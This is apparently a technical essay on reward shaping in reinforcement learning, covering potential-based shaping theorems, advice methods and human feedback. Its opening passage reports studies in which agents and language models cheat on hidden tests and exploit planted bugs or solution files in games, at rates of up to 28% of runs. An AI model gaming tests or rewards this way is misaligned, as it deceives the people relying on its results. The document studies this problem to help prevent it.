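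These results are compatible, because the effect of capability depends on which behaviour earns the most training reward. Stopping the car on the slip road earned more than merging, so a better optimiser was more likely to do it. In SpecBench, a working program passes every visible test, so cheating cannot score higher, and a stronger model is better able to write the working program. A maze with a misleading distance reward is similar, because the right route earns the most and a better explorer should find it. Before blaming a strong agent or a complex game, a designer can ask whether the intended behaviour would have scored higher than what the agent did.

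In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden test results among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. Length explained about a fifth of the variation. A likely reason for the trend is that longer programs had almost no more visible tests than shorter ones. The shortest programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the longest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests. Similarly, a fixed set of bonuses would leave more of the play unchecked in a larger game. More search in SpecBench didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened it.

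Harder games can also increase cheating even when the exploits and the agent stay the same. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. They then made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Across most of the five language models and three puzzles, the share of games with cheating rose steadily with difficulty. The puzzles had become harder to solve honestly, while the exploits were as easy to use as before.

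Skill at these games did not predict cheating. In a wider test of twelve models on 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate in games without cheating, 58%, and Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, 40%. Both cheated in about 9% of their runs, while other models cheated in up to 28%. Roth and colleagues did not train the models on the games, so their results concern a tendency the models already had. An agent that learns from scratch could respond to difficulty in a similar way for a simpler reason. The harder it is to win, the more practice the agent gets at collecting bonuses before it first receives the reward for winning.

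## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

An agent will pace beside the goal instead of finishing if pacing earns more training reward. Potential-based shaping removes that incentive because the extra reward it adds over a whole game comes to the same total whatever the agent does. This provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but the guarantee doesn't cover how long an agent takes to find one.

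### The theorem

For a move from s to s′, potential-based shaping adds to the task's own reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent itself uses. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly mistaken one.

The shortest proof adds up the extra reward over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to sₙ:

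[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens to every potential in between. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows, two terms survive:

total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so this term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a game that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the first term disappears without that condition. Chance doesn't affect the result, because the sum is the same for every possible course of the game and therefore for the average.

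The same argument applies to policies other than the best one, so a policy whose return was 0.02 below the best is still 0.02 below it with shaping. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that optimal policies involving chance also stay optimal. The potential can depend on things the agent can't see, such as pieces hidden by fog, because the terms still cancel. The agent will then receive rewards it can't predict, which adds noise, but its best policy won't change.

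In the earlier corridor, the goal was five steps from the start and worth 1, each step closer earned a bonus of 0.1, and γ was 0.99. Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with a potential that rises from 0 at the start to 0.4 beside the goal and is 0 at the goal.

| Return from the start | Bonus for each step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1.45 | 0.96 |
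| Pace at the start for ever | 5.03 | 0 |
| Walk four steps, then pace | 5.17 | 0 |

The first four steps towards the goal still earn nearly 0.1 each, so the agent gets early feedback. The last step subtracts 0.4, which cancels the shaping reward collected so far and leaves only the discounted reward for reaching the goal. The discount factor in F has to match the agent's own. If F were simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), pacing at the start would return 0.05. That is harmless here, but with a larger potential or a smaller goal reward, pacing could be worth more than reaching the goal.

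### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) use a similar construction with three states in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. The bonus for getting closer shows how it works.

An agent at A can move straight to the exit, C, or go through B. Each move counts as getting closer and earns a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the direct move earns 0.1 in bonuses and the detour earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Suppose the task itself gives a reward of 0.045 for the direct move and nothing for the detour. The direct move is right, but its training reward is 0.145, compared with 0.19 for the detour. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it adds the same total, −Φ(A), to both routes.

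This proof constructs a task to defeat a particular bonus, so it doesn't show that the bonus does harm in the task at hand. In the corridor, any bonus below about 0.02 would have left the goal worth reaching. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in each task. But to use changes other than scaling and potential-based shaping, a designer has to know something about how the task's states and rewards are related. This is easy to learn in a corridor but hard in a strategy game, where potentials are attractive mainly because they don't require such knowledge.

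### Potentials as starting Q-values

The theorem compares policies after learning has finished. The effect of shaping during learning is clearest in tabular Q-learning, where Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

One agent receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros. Another receives no shaping, but the entries for each state s start at Φ(s). If both agents experience the same move, the first agent's error is

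r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's entries are higher by the potential of each state, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so both agents make the same correction, and the gap between their tables stays at Φ(s) after every move. On the five-by-five board, with a learning rate of 0.5, the first step to the right raises the entry for that move by 0.045 in both tables.

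The agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change how they compare. Most common methods work this way, including those that usually take the best action and occasionally a random one. Wiewiora concluded that a designer who stores Q-values in a table should initialize them with the potential instead of changing the reward.

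A potential is thus a first guess at what each state is worth, and experience gradually overwrites it. Q-learning converges to the right values from any starting table, provided the agent keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate suitably, so a bad potential doesn't change the values the agent eventually learns. It can still slow learning considerably, because starting values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find the goal, as Koenig and Simmons showed.

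Potential-based shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the initial Q-values if the potential changes during training, because the initial values are set before those changes are known. But *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that shaping still preserves the optimal policies if the shaping reward for each move uses the potentials the two states had when the agent visited them.

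### When a game stops

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example where it doesn't. From one state, an agent can end the game at either of two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first goal gives a reward of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the worthless goal whenever γ is above about 0.1, as it is in practically all applications.

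An earlier remedy was to give no shaping reward on the final move. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back one step, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end. The potential of the final state has to be zero, as in the `potential` code for the five-by-five board.

In a strategy game, setting the potential to zero when the game ends can look like a bug. Suppose a player far ahead on land has a potential of 0.4, and its next move wins the game for a reward of 1. The shaped reward for that move is only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If a programmer removes the deduction to correct this, the agent keeps a bonus for the land it holds at the end, and may give up some chance of winning to hold more land.

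Researchers often stop training games after a fixed number of moves. Grześ applies the same rule to these games: the state where the game stops must have a potential of zero, even if it keeps its usual potential in games that pass through it. This is correct if the learning program treats the cut-off as the end of the game and counts no reward after it. Some programs instead add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by playing on. That estimate includes future shaping rewards, so the final state must keep its usual potential for the shaping terms to cancel.

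### Slow learning with a perfect potential

The ideal potential seems to be the true value of each state, V*(s). With Φ = V*, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a lower one, so the agent should be able to judge each action almost immediately.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one, and the task gave a reward only for entering the goal. They used Q-learning with V* as the potential and varied only the initial value in the Q-table.

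| Starting Q-value | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Did not converge |
| 0 | Improved quickly, but took much longer to settle |
| Just below 0 | Converged quickly and stayed stable |
| −1 | Did not converge |

The reason lies in the first update to each entry. If every entry starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its entry only when

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

If the table's entries start at 1, even the best action's entry drops when it is tried, because its shaped reward is 0, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. The table has about 2,500 entries, so 100,000 steps allow about 40 updates for each. In the paper's other grid experiments, γ was 0.95 and the learning rate was 0.1. With those settings, one update lowers an entry near 1 by only about 0.5%. If the entries start at −1, even bumping into a wall raises an entry, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first.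 Starting at 0 keeps the best action's entry level with those of untried actions. If the entries start just below 0, the best action's entry rises and the others fall, as the designer intended.

Müller and Kudenko's text gives the best starting value as 0.01, probably because a minus sign is missing. They call the value pessimistic and argue for one slightly below zero. By the inequality above, a starting value of 0.01 would also lower the entry for the best action the first time it is tried.

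Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant in every state except terminal ones:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1)

This adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the game, but doesn't change the designer's ranking of states. If r is the reward for an ordinary move, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels the effect of both the starting values and the ordinary reward. In further grid experiments, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and a reward only at the goal, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

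The shift has a drawback at the end of the game. Terminal potentials must stay at zero, so the final move earns an extra reward of b/(1 − γ). Suppose each move has a reward of −1, the value table starts at zero and γ is 0.95. The right shift is then b = 1, and the extra reward is 20. In the long run this gives finishing no advantage, because an agent that never finished would receive an extra 1 per move, which also has a discounted total of 20. But an agent early in training has only seen the single reward of 20, and it gets that reward for any ending, including running out of time. In Müller and Kudenko's experiment, some runs with this shift converged very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier game had timed out.

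### Potentials that are too large or too smooth

A designer whose potential has little effect may be tempted to multiply it by ten. Müller and Kudenko derived a limit on this for tasks that pay r_goal for reaching the goal and r for any other move. Reaching the goal should look better than the starting Q-value, and ending anywhere else should look worse. Both hold only if

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

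for every state from which the game can end. With a table of zeros and a reward of 1 at the goal only, the potential has to lie between 0 and 1. On the five-by-five board it is 0.7 beside the exit, so the agent's first success earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the designer multiplied the potential by ten, the first success would earn 1 − 7 = −6, and the agent would at first learn to avoid the exit. In a task where every move costs the same, including the one that reaches the goal, the two limits coincide and no potential can satisfy them.

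Small steps cause another problem. With γ = 0.99, an agent that improves its position from a potential of 10 to 10.1 receives

0.99 × 10.1 − 10 = −0.001

Shaping can penalize an agent for making progress. With a positive potential, this happens whenever the gain in potential is smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.101 when Φ(s) = 10 and γ = 0.99. The threshold rises with the potential, so it is highest near the goal. With a negative potential, shaping can reward the agent for losing ground or standing still. At the same γ, slipping from −10 to −10.1 earns 0.001, and staying at −10 earns 0.1.

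The theorem still holds in these cases. At a potential of 10, standing still earns a shaping reward of -0.1, so a small step forward is better. But if the agent's value table starts at zero, the good move's negative reward lowers its entry before the agent has learned that standing still is worse. Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest step forward that earns a positive reward is the same size everywhere.

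The size of the game affects the shaping reward. If the designer extended the code for the five-by-five board to ten by ten, still adding 0.1 to the potential for each step closer, with γ = 0.9, the tenth step along the shortest route would earn no shaping reward and every later step would earn a penalty. The optimal policy would not change, and the knowledge in the code would be just as accurate.

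The potential ranks the states correctly in both of these problems, but a potential can also rank them wrongly. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a simulated walking robot whose true state values are 5.5 when its body is stable and 5.0 when it is unstable, so the ideal potential adds a reward of 0.5 for regaining balance. A designer might instead estimate the values from recordings of another walker, which reacts to disturbances that the robot can't observe. Recordings of a skilled walker give 10 for both states, so the potential no longer encourages balance. Recordings of a clumsy walker give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so the robot receives a penalty of 19 for regaining balance.

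Li and colleagues therefore compute a conservative upper bound on each state's value from such recordings and use it as the potential. They prove a better regret bound with this shaping than without it for a Q-learning method with exploration bonuses. Their theorem applies to a potential used to shape the reward, whereas Gupta and colleagues' theorem applies to a guess used inside the algorithm.

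### Neural networks and complete returns

A designer can fill a table with chosen Q-values, but a neural network's initial outputs are more or less random. Müller and Kudenko found Q-values between about −1 and 1 in untrained networks. Each update for one state also changes the outputs for others, so the network's estimate for a state may have moved a long way by the time the agent first reaches it. Pretraining the network to output Φ is not equivalent to shaping either, because later updates can distort its outputs for states the agent hasn't visited. One version of Wiewiora's result does carry over to networks. If the designer adds a fixed Φ(s) to the network's output, the errors are the same as with shaping, by the same algebra as for the table.

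Müller and Kudenko also tested their shift with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of -1. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and it learned the best policies with 1, which cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Shifts of zero or less sped up learning, while positive shifts kept performance close to zero. So although the shift has no effect on the optimal policy, it determined whether the agent learned the task within the training allowed.

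A potential may give policy-gradient agents no guidance. In their simplest form, these agents learn from complete returns, and the shaping rewards from state s to the end of the game sum to −Φ(s) whichever move the agent makes. This shifts every return from s by the same amount, which may reduce noise but doesn't show which move was better. Algorithms such as PPO usually replace the later part of the return with a learned estimate, so shaping can guide the agent while those estimates are wrong.

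Grześ describes a similar case in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the task and plans as if every poorly explored state had the maximum possible value. Planning finds the same policy with or without the shaping reward, so even a very informative potential has no effect on exploration if it is zero in the poorly explored states.

These limits may help explain why gains in larger tasks can be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared two ways of rewarding a simulated humanoid robot for walking, one based on the current value of Φ and the other on improvements in it. The second, potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but was much less sensitive to the size of the reward, which made it easier to tune.

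### Games with several players

In a game with several players, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimum to preserve. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. With the other players' policies held fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent task, so the sum cancels as before and that player's best reply stays the same. Lu and colleagues proved the same result with a separate potential for each player, and also proved that the potential-based form is necessary in the same sense as for a single agent.

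Many games have more than one equilibrium, and shaping can change which one the players learn. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two cooperating agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, where the reward is 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents then pick one of two actions, and the reward is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe and matching on the risky branch are both equilibria.

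They trained pairs of Q-learning agents 100 times under each of four conditions.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching | The best equilibrium in 100% of runs |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe equilibrium, never the best one |
| Bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | Mismatching, which is not an equilibrium |

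The theorem held in the third condition, because the agents still ended in an equilibrium of the original game. They converged after about 10,000 games, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping, so a researcher who measured only convergence speed would have preferred the harmful potential to no shaping.

The rule about terminal states also matters in this experiment. The agents acted three times per game, and on the last action the shaping took back the reward for mismatching. Grześ showed that if the same game stops after two actions and the mismatched state keeps a large enough potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium.

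In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice between equilibria matters less, because each player's expected result is the same in all of them. But neither proof shows that learning agents will reach an equilibrium. If two copies in self-play stop training early, both may have weaknesses that a third player can exploit. A potential can influence what those weaknesses are, because it affects which positions the copies explore.

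## Advice about which action to take

A designer often knows what to do in certain positions but can't score every position, as a potential function requires. The agent can follow such advice on some of its moves and still learn only from the game's own reward. Bad advice may then waste the agent's time, but it can't make pacing beside the goal worth more than finishing, because the agent earns nothing for following it. Bad advice can have that effect if the designer turns it into an extra reward.

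### Three ways to use advice

The most direct way to turn advice into reward is to reward the agent each time it takes an advised action. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the exit in the bottom right corner, giving a reward of 1 for every move right or down. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, alternating right and left forever has a return of about 50, compared with about 32 for the direct route. The agent learned such a cycle, and its performance got worse as training went on.

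Advice can also become a potential over pairs of states and actions, Φ(s, a). The shaping reward is then

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Added up over a game, everything cancels except −Φ(s, a), as it does for an ordinary potential. But this remainder now depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best. The agent has to undo the change by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). If its Q-values start at zero, this sum starts at Φ, so the agent favours advised actions from its first move and experience gradually corrects the preference.

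Finding a potential that produces the reward the designer wants is hard. Suppose Φ is 1 for every advised action and 0 for the rest. Two advised actions in a row then earn 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, so the reward for following the advice vanishes and only the initial preference remains.

A third option is to bias the choice of action and leave the reward alone. Najar and Chetouani describe two versions. In action biasing, the agent picks the action with the highest

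Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

where H is high for advised actions and β sets the strength of the advice. In control sharing, the agent takes the advised action with probability β and otherwise chooses for itself. The advice enters the Q-values in neither case. A strong enough bias can still send the agent in circles, but only while the bias lasts.

Policy-gradient agents need more care, because their standard update assumes that each action came from the policy they are learning. If outside code overrides an action, the agent adjusts its policy for a choice it didn't make. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) instead multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the adviser's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent gives left 0.6 and right 0.4, and the adviser gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the agent goes right with probability 0.73. Training then uses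 this combined policy.

One test of the method used a simulated robot that had to dock with a charging station without falling off a table. Hand-written code turned the robot away from the edges and lined it up near the station. The robot learned better with the combined policy than when the same code overrode its actions, and it learned slowly with no advice. However, if the adviser allows only one action in a state, the update there is zero, so the agent's own policy learns nothing from that state and may depend on the adviser there permanently.

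### An attempt to accept any advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to write any advice reward A(s, a), such as 1 for moving right or down, and still keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Their method learns the potential during training:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here β is a learning rate. This has the form of a Q-value update, with −A as the reward. It uses the agent's actual next action a′ instead of the best one, a variant of Q-learning called Sarsa. Φ therefore comes to estimate the future advice reward with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, the term in brackets averages zero, which means that on average

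γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent receives the reward the designer wrote, expressed as a difference in potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the total extra reward is −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, there seems to be no extra reward to undo.

On the grid, the method learned much faster than an agent without advice. The second test was cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, with games of up to 10,000 steps. The advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole leans.

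| Extra reward in cart-pole | Average steps balanced, all of training | Last tenth of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Reward for following the rule | 6,821 | 9,511 |
| The rule itself as a potential | 3,963 | 8,618 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 8,292 | 9,860 |
| Potential learned from the rule | 9,181 | 9,982 |

Each row uses the discount factor that worked best for it. With γ = 0.8 for every row, the learned potential still came first, at 8,662 steps in the last tenth of training, while using the rule itself as a potential gave only 80. The plain reward did no obvious harm, because an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps the pole up. The advice was good in both tasks, so neither experiment tested whether the method would protect an agent from bad advice.

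### Where the proof fails

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s at time t, and write Φₜ for the potential at that moment. The extra reward from then on is

[γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″, a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′)] + …

The terms cancel in pairs and leave −Φₜ(s, a). The original proof started the sum at time zero for every state and action, which gave −Φ₀(s, a). That is right only for the first move of training. For every later move, the Q-values contain the current potential, which is no longer zero.

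Suppose moving up is worth 0.5 and moving down 0.4, but the advice favours down. Suppose also that Φₜ has reached −0.3 for down and is still 0 for up. The agent learns a Q-value of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for down and 0.5 for up, so it chooses down even though up is worth more. Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials doesn't have this problem, because a potential that depends only on the state shifts both values equally.

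The method's two claimed properties also conflict. If the shaping reward matches the advice, the agent is in effect maximising the task's reward plus the advice reward, which sent the first grid agent in circles. The agent with the learned potential probably avoided the loop because its shaping reward matches the advice only after Φ settles, and the experiment lasted just 100 games.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw on a grid of four squares, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. They then corrected the method so that the agent chose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a), and the agent found the best route despite the bad advice.

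With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice at all, because its Q-values lag behind Φ. If they were up to date, adding Φₜ would cancel the advice exactly. But good advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, while the Q-values still reflect the smaller rewards that earlier values of Φ produced. Suppose the advised action is worth 0.5 and another action is worth 0.45. If past shaping has added 0.2 to the advised action's Q-value but Φₜ is now −0.3, its score is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the agent picks the other action.

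### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the learned Φ but takes it out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task's reward alone and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is the advice reward with its sign reversed, subtracting it favours actions that lead to more advised moves. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each game until it reaches zero, so a larger C makes the advice last longer. Once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, and the advice no longer affects which policy is best.

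| Method | Bad advice, four squares | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Did not find the best route | Faster on the 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole |
| Corrected | Found the best route | Slower on four squares, no gain on the larger tasks |
| PIES | Found the best route | Slightly faster on four squares, clearly faster on the larger tasks |

The evidence that PIES can withstand bad advice comes only from the grid of four squares, because the tests on the 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tuned C separately for good and bad advice. On the four squares, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the bad advice was gone after five games. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. In a large game, bad advice that fades too slowly could last for most of the training budget, leaving too little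 training afterwards for PIES's guarantee to be of much use.

### Praise and blame as judgements of an action

The difference between reward and advice also matters when a person watches an agent and says "good" or "bad". If each "good" becomes a reward of 1, an agent praised for every step forward has an incentive to walk back and forth, just like an agent that earns a bonus for getting closer.

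Unlike an ordinary reward, praise often already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. A chess teacher who praises a sacrifice is thinking of the attack that follows, so adding the praise for later moves would count the same benefit twice. Najar and Chetouani note that Dorigo and Colombetti avoided this double counting in 1994 by setting the discount factor to zero, which makes the trainer's score a direct rating of the action.

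TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how a person would rate each action. Since people take time to react, it spreads each rating over the actions of the last few moments. Knox and Stone later compared discount factors for these predicted ratings and found that zero worked best. They also tried eight ways of combining Ĥ with the task's own reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports that action biasing and control sharing, which use the ratings only to choose actions, consistently did best.

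Griffith and colleagues went further and stopped treating praise as a quantity. Their algorithm, Advise, counts how often the teacher has called an action right, minus how often the teacher has called it wrong. If this difference is Δ and the teacher is right with probability C, the probability that the action is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a teacher is right 80% of the time, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is optimal, and three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.98. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the same lead of three gives 0.65. When several actions are available, Advise also uses the labels on the other actions, assuming that only one action is optimal. It then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own estimates of which action is best, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many points a "right" is worth.

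They compared the methods in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. The table gives the Pac-Man results as the gain in total reward over an agent without feedback, relative to the maximum possible.

| Simulated teacher | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Labels one move in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
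| Labels half the moves, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Labels every move, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |

Advise lost almost no performance with the unreliable teacher, while control sharing did very badly. Part of the gap arose because Advise used an accurate figure for the teacher's reliability, while the other methods kept settings that Griffith and colleagues had tuned for a perfect teacher. So biasing the choice of action doesn't protect an agent from bad advice unless the agent also has a sensible estimate of how far to trust that advice.

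The game boards had only 25 and 16 squares, so the agents could store a separate count of labels for each state. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced these counts with a neural network that generalises between states. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average. Real teachers may be harder to interpret than simulated ones. Najar and Chetouani report that people who can give only praise and blame also use them to suggest what the agent should do next. A method that treats every "good" as a judgment of the last action will misinterpret those suggestions.

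### Advice in easier and harder games

Early work suggested that advice helps more in harder tasks. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a Minecraft-like maze in which an agent had to find an object using first-person images. The agent consulted a simulated adviser mainly when it had little confidence in its own network. Advice made no difference on an easy map, where the agent soon found the best route anyway. On a hard map with more dead ends, advice made learning faster and much more reliable.

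Lin and colleagues' advised agent did no better than one without advice when the advice was 50% accurate. Yet Frazier and Riedl (2019), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, found that advice with 50% accuracy was better than none, even though the agent without advice had 50% more moves per game. The two studies defined accuracy differently. Lin and colleagues' adviser answered yes or no for each action, so advice with 50% accuracy carried no information. Frazier and Riedl's adviser named the best of four directions half the time and a random one otherwise, so it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent exploring at random.

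*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) reports harm from advice in a very simple version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts and described each position by simple facts, such as whether the kangaroo was on a ladder. They then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent started to climb down ladders just to climb up again.

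The Q-learning update explains how a correct rule can have this effect. Suppose the baby is near the top of the ladder and walking to the baby is worth 1, but the designer has raised the value of climbing to 1.5. With γ = 0.99, stepping back onto the ladder then appears to be worth 0.99 × 1.5, or about 1.49. The update has spread the inflated value to an action that the rule never recommended. A bias that affected only the choice of action, and not the Q-values, would not have spread this way.

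Golivand and colleagues' scores don't quite match their description of the loop. They asked the language model GPT-5 for a short list of near-optimal rules and measured how many the trained agent followed.

| Help for the agent | No threats (3 rules) | With a monkey (4 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| Fixed ladder advice | 100% | 25% |
| Shaping reward | 100% | 25% |
| Fixed advice and shaping reward | 67% | 25% |
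| Expert's answers, action only | – | 75% |
| Expert's answers, action and reason | – | 100% |

By this measure, the fixed advice did no harm on its own. The score fell only when Golivand and colleagues combined the advice with a shaping reward, and it fell by the equivalent of one rule out of three. The loop may have slowed training or lowered the agent's return without changing which rules the agent followed in the end, but the scores don't measure either effect.

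In the last two rows, the agent could ask an expert up to three questions about the positions where it was least certain. Including a reason with the advice showed the agent when the advice applied. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the expert could advise surfacing because oxygen was low, which applied whatever else was on the screen. Adding reasons raised the agent's average return in Seaquest from 40 to 110 after 300,000 training steps.

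Without threats, the agent already followed every rule, so advice could only lower its score or leave it unchanged. With the monkey, the agent had plenty of room to improve, and targeted advice helped a great deal. The fixed rule about ladders made no difference, perhaps because climbing was no longer the main difficulty. These results don't fit the view that hand-written feedback works in simple tasks and fails in complex ones. But the lists of rules were very short, and even the harder version of Kangaroo was simpler than the original game, so the study provides little evidence about advice in a long strategy game.

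## What people and language models write as reward functions

The experiments so far don't show how good an ordinary designer's feedback function would be. Two studies tested this by asking programmers to write feedback functions for a task and then training agents on them. Language models can now write these functions too, which makes it easy to try many of them.

### Students and experts on three games

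For *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues recruited 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers who had worked with reinforcement learning. Each participant tried to speed up a Q-learning agent in one of three games.

| Game | What the agent has to do | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | Carry a ball past one opponent on an 8-by-8 grid | about 41,000 |
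| Pursuit | Catch a prey with two predators on a 20-by-20 grid | about 46 million |
| Mario | Get through the video game Super Mario Bros, avoiding enemies and gaps | over 100 billion |

The study compared shaping rewards with two other kinds of help. Abstractions merge states that the designer considers equivalent, and similarity functions make the agent apply part of each update to similar states and actions. Students had 45 minutes for each method, with a week between methods. The soccer students wrote no shaping rewards because Rosenfeld and colleagues supplied one, so only the expert's shaping reward counts for that game.

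| Game | Students' shaping rewards that beat the plain learner | Students' shaping rewards that didn't | Expert's shaping reward | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | – | – | Faster than the plain learner | about 30 minutes |
| Pursuit | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Faster than the plain learner | about 3 hours |
| Mario | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 | Faster than the plain learner | about 2 hours |

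In Pursuit, 14 of the 16 students chose to reward a predator for moving towards the prey and discourage every other move. Averaged over training, the students' shaping rewards cut the time to catch the prey from 144 turns to 45. By the end of training the gap was smaller, at 25 turns with shaping and 36 without.

The equivalent rule for Mario is to reward moving right, towards the princess. This rule works badly because Mario also has to avoid enemies and gaps, and collect coins. On average, the students' Mario agents scored below the plain learner.

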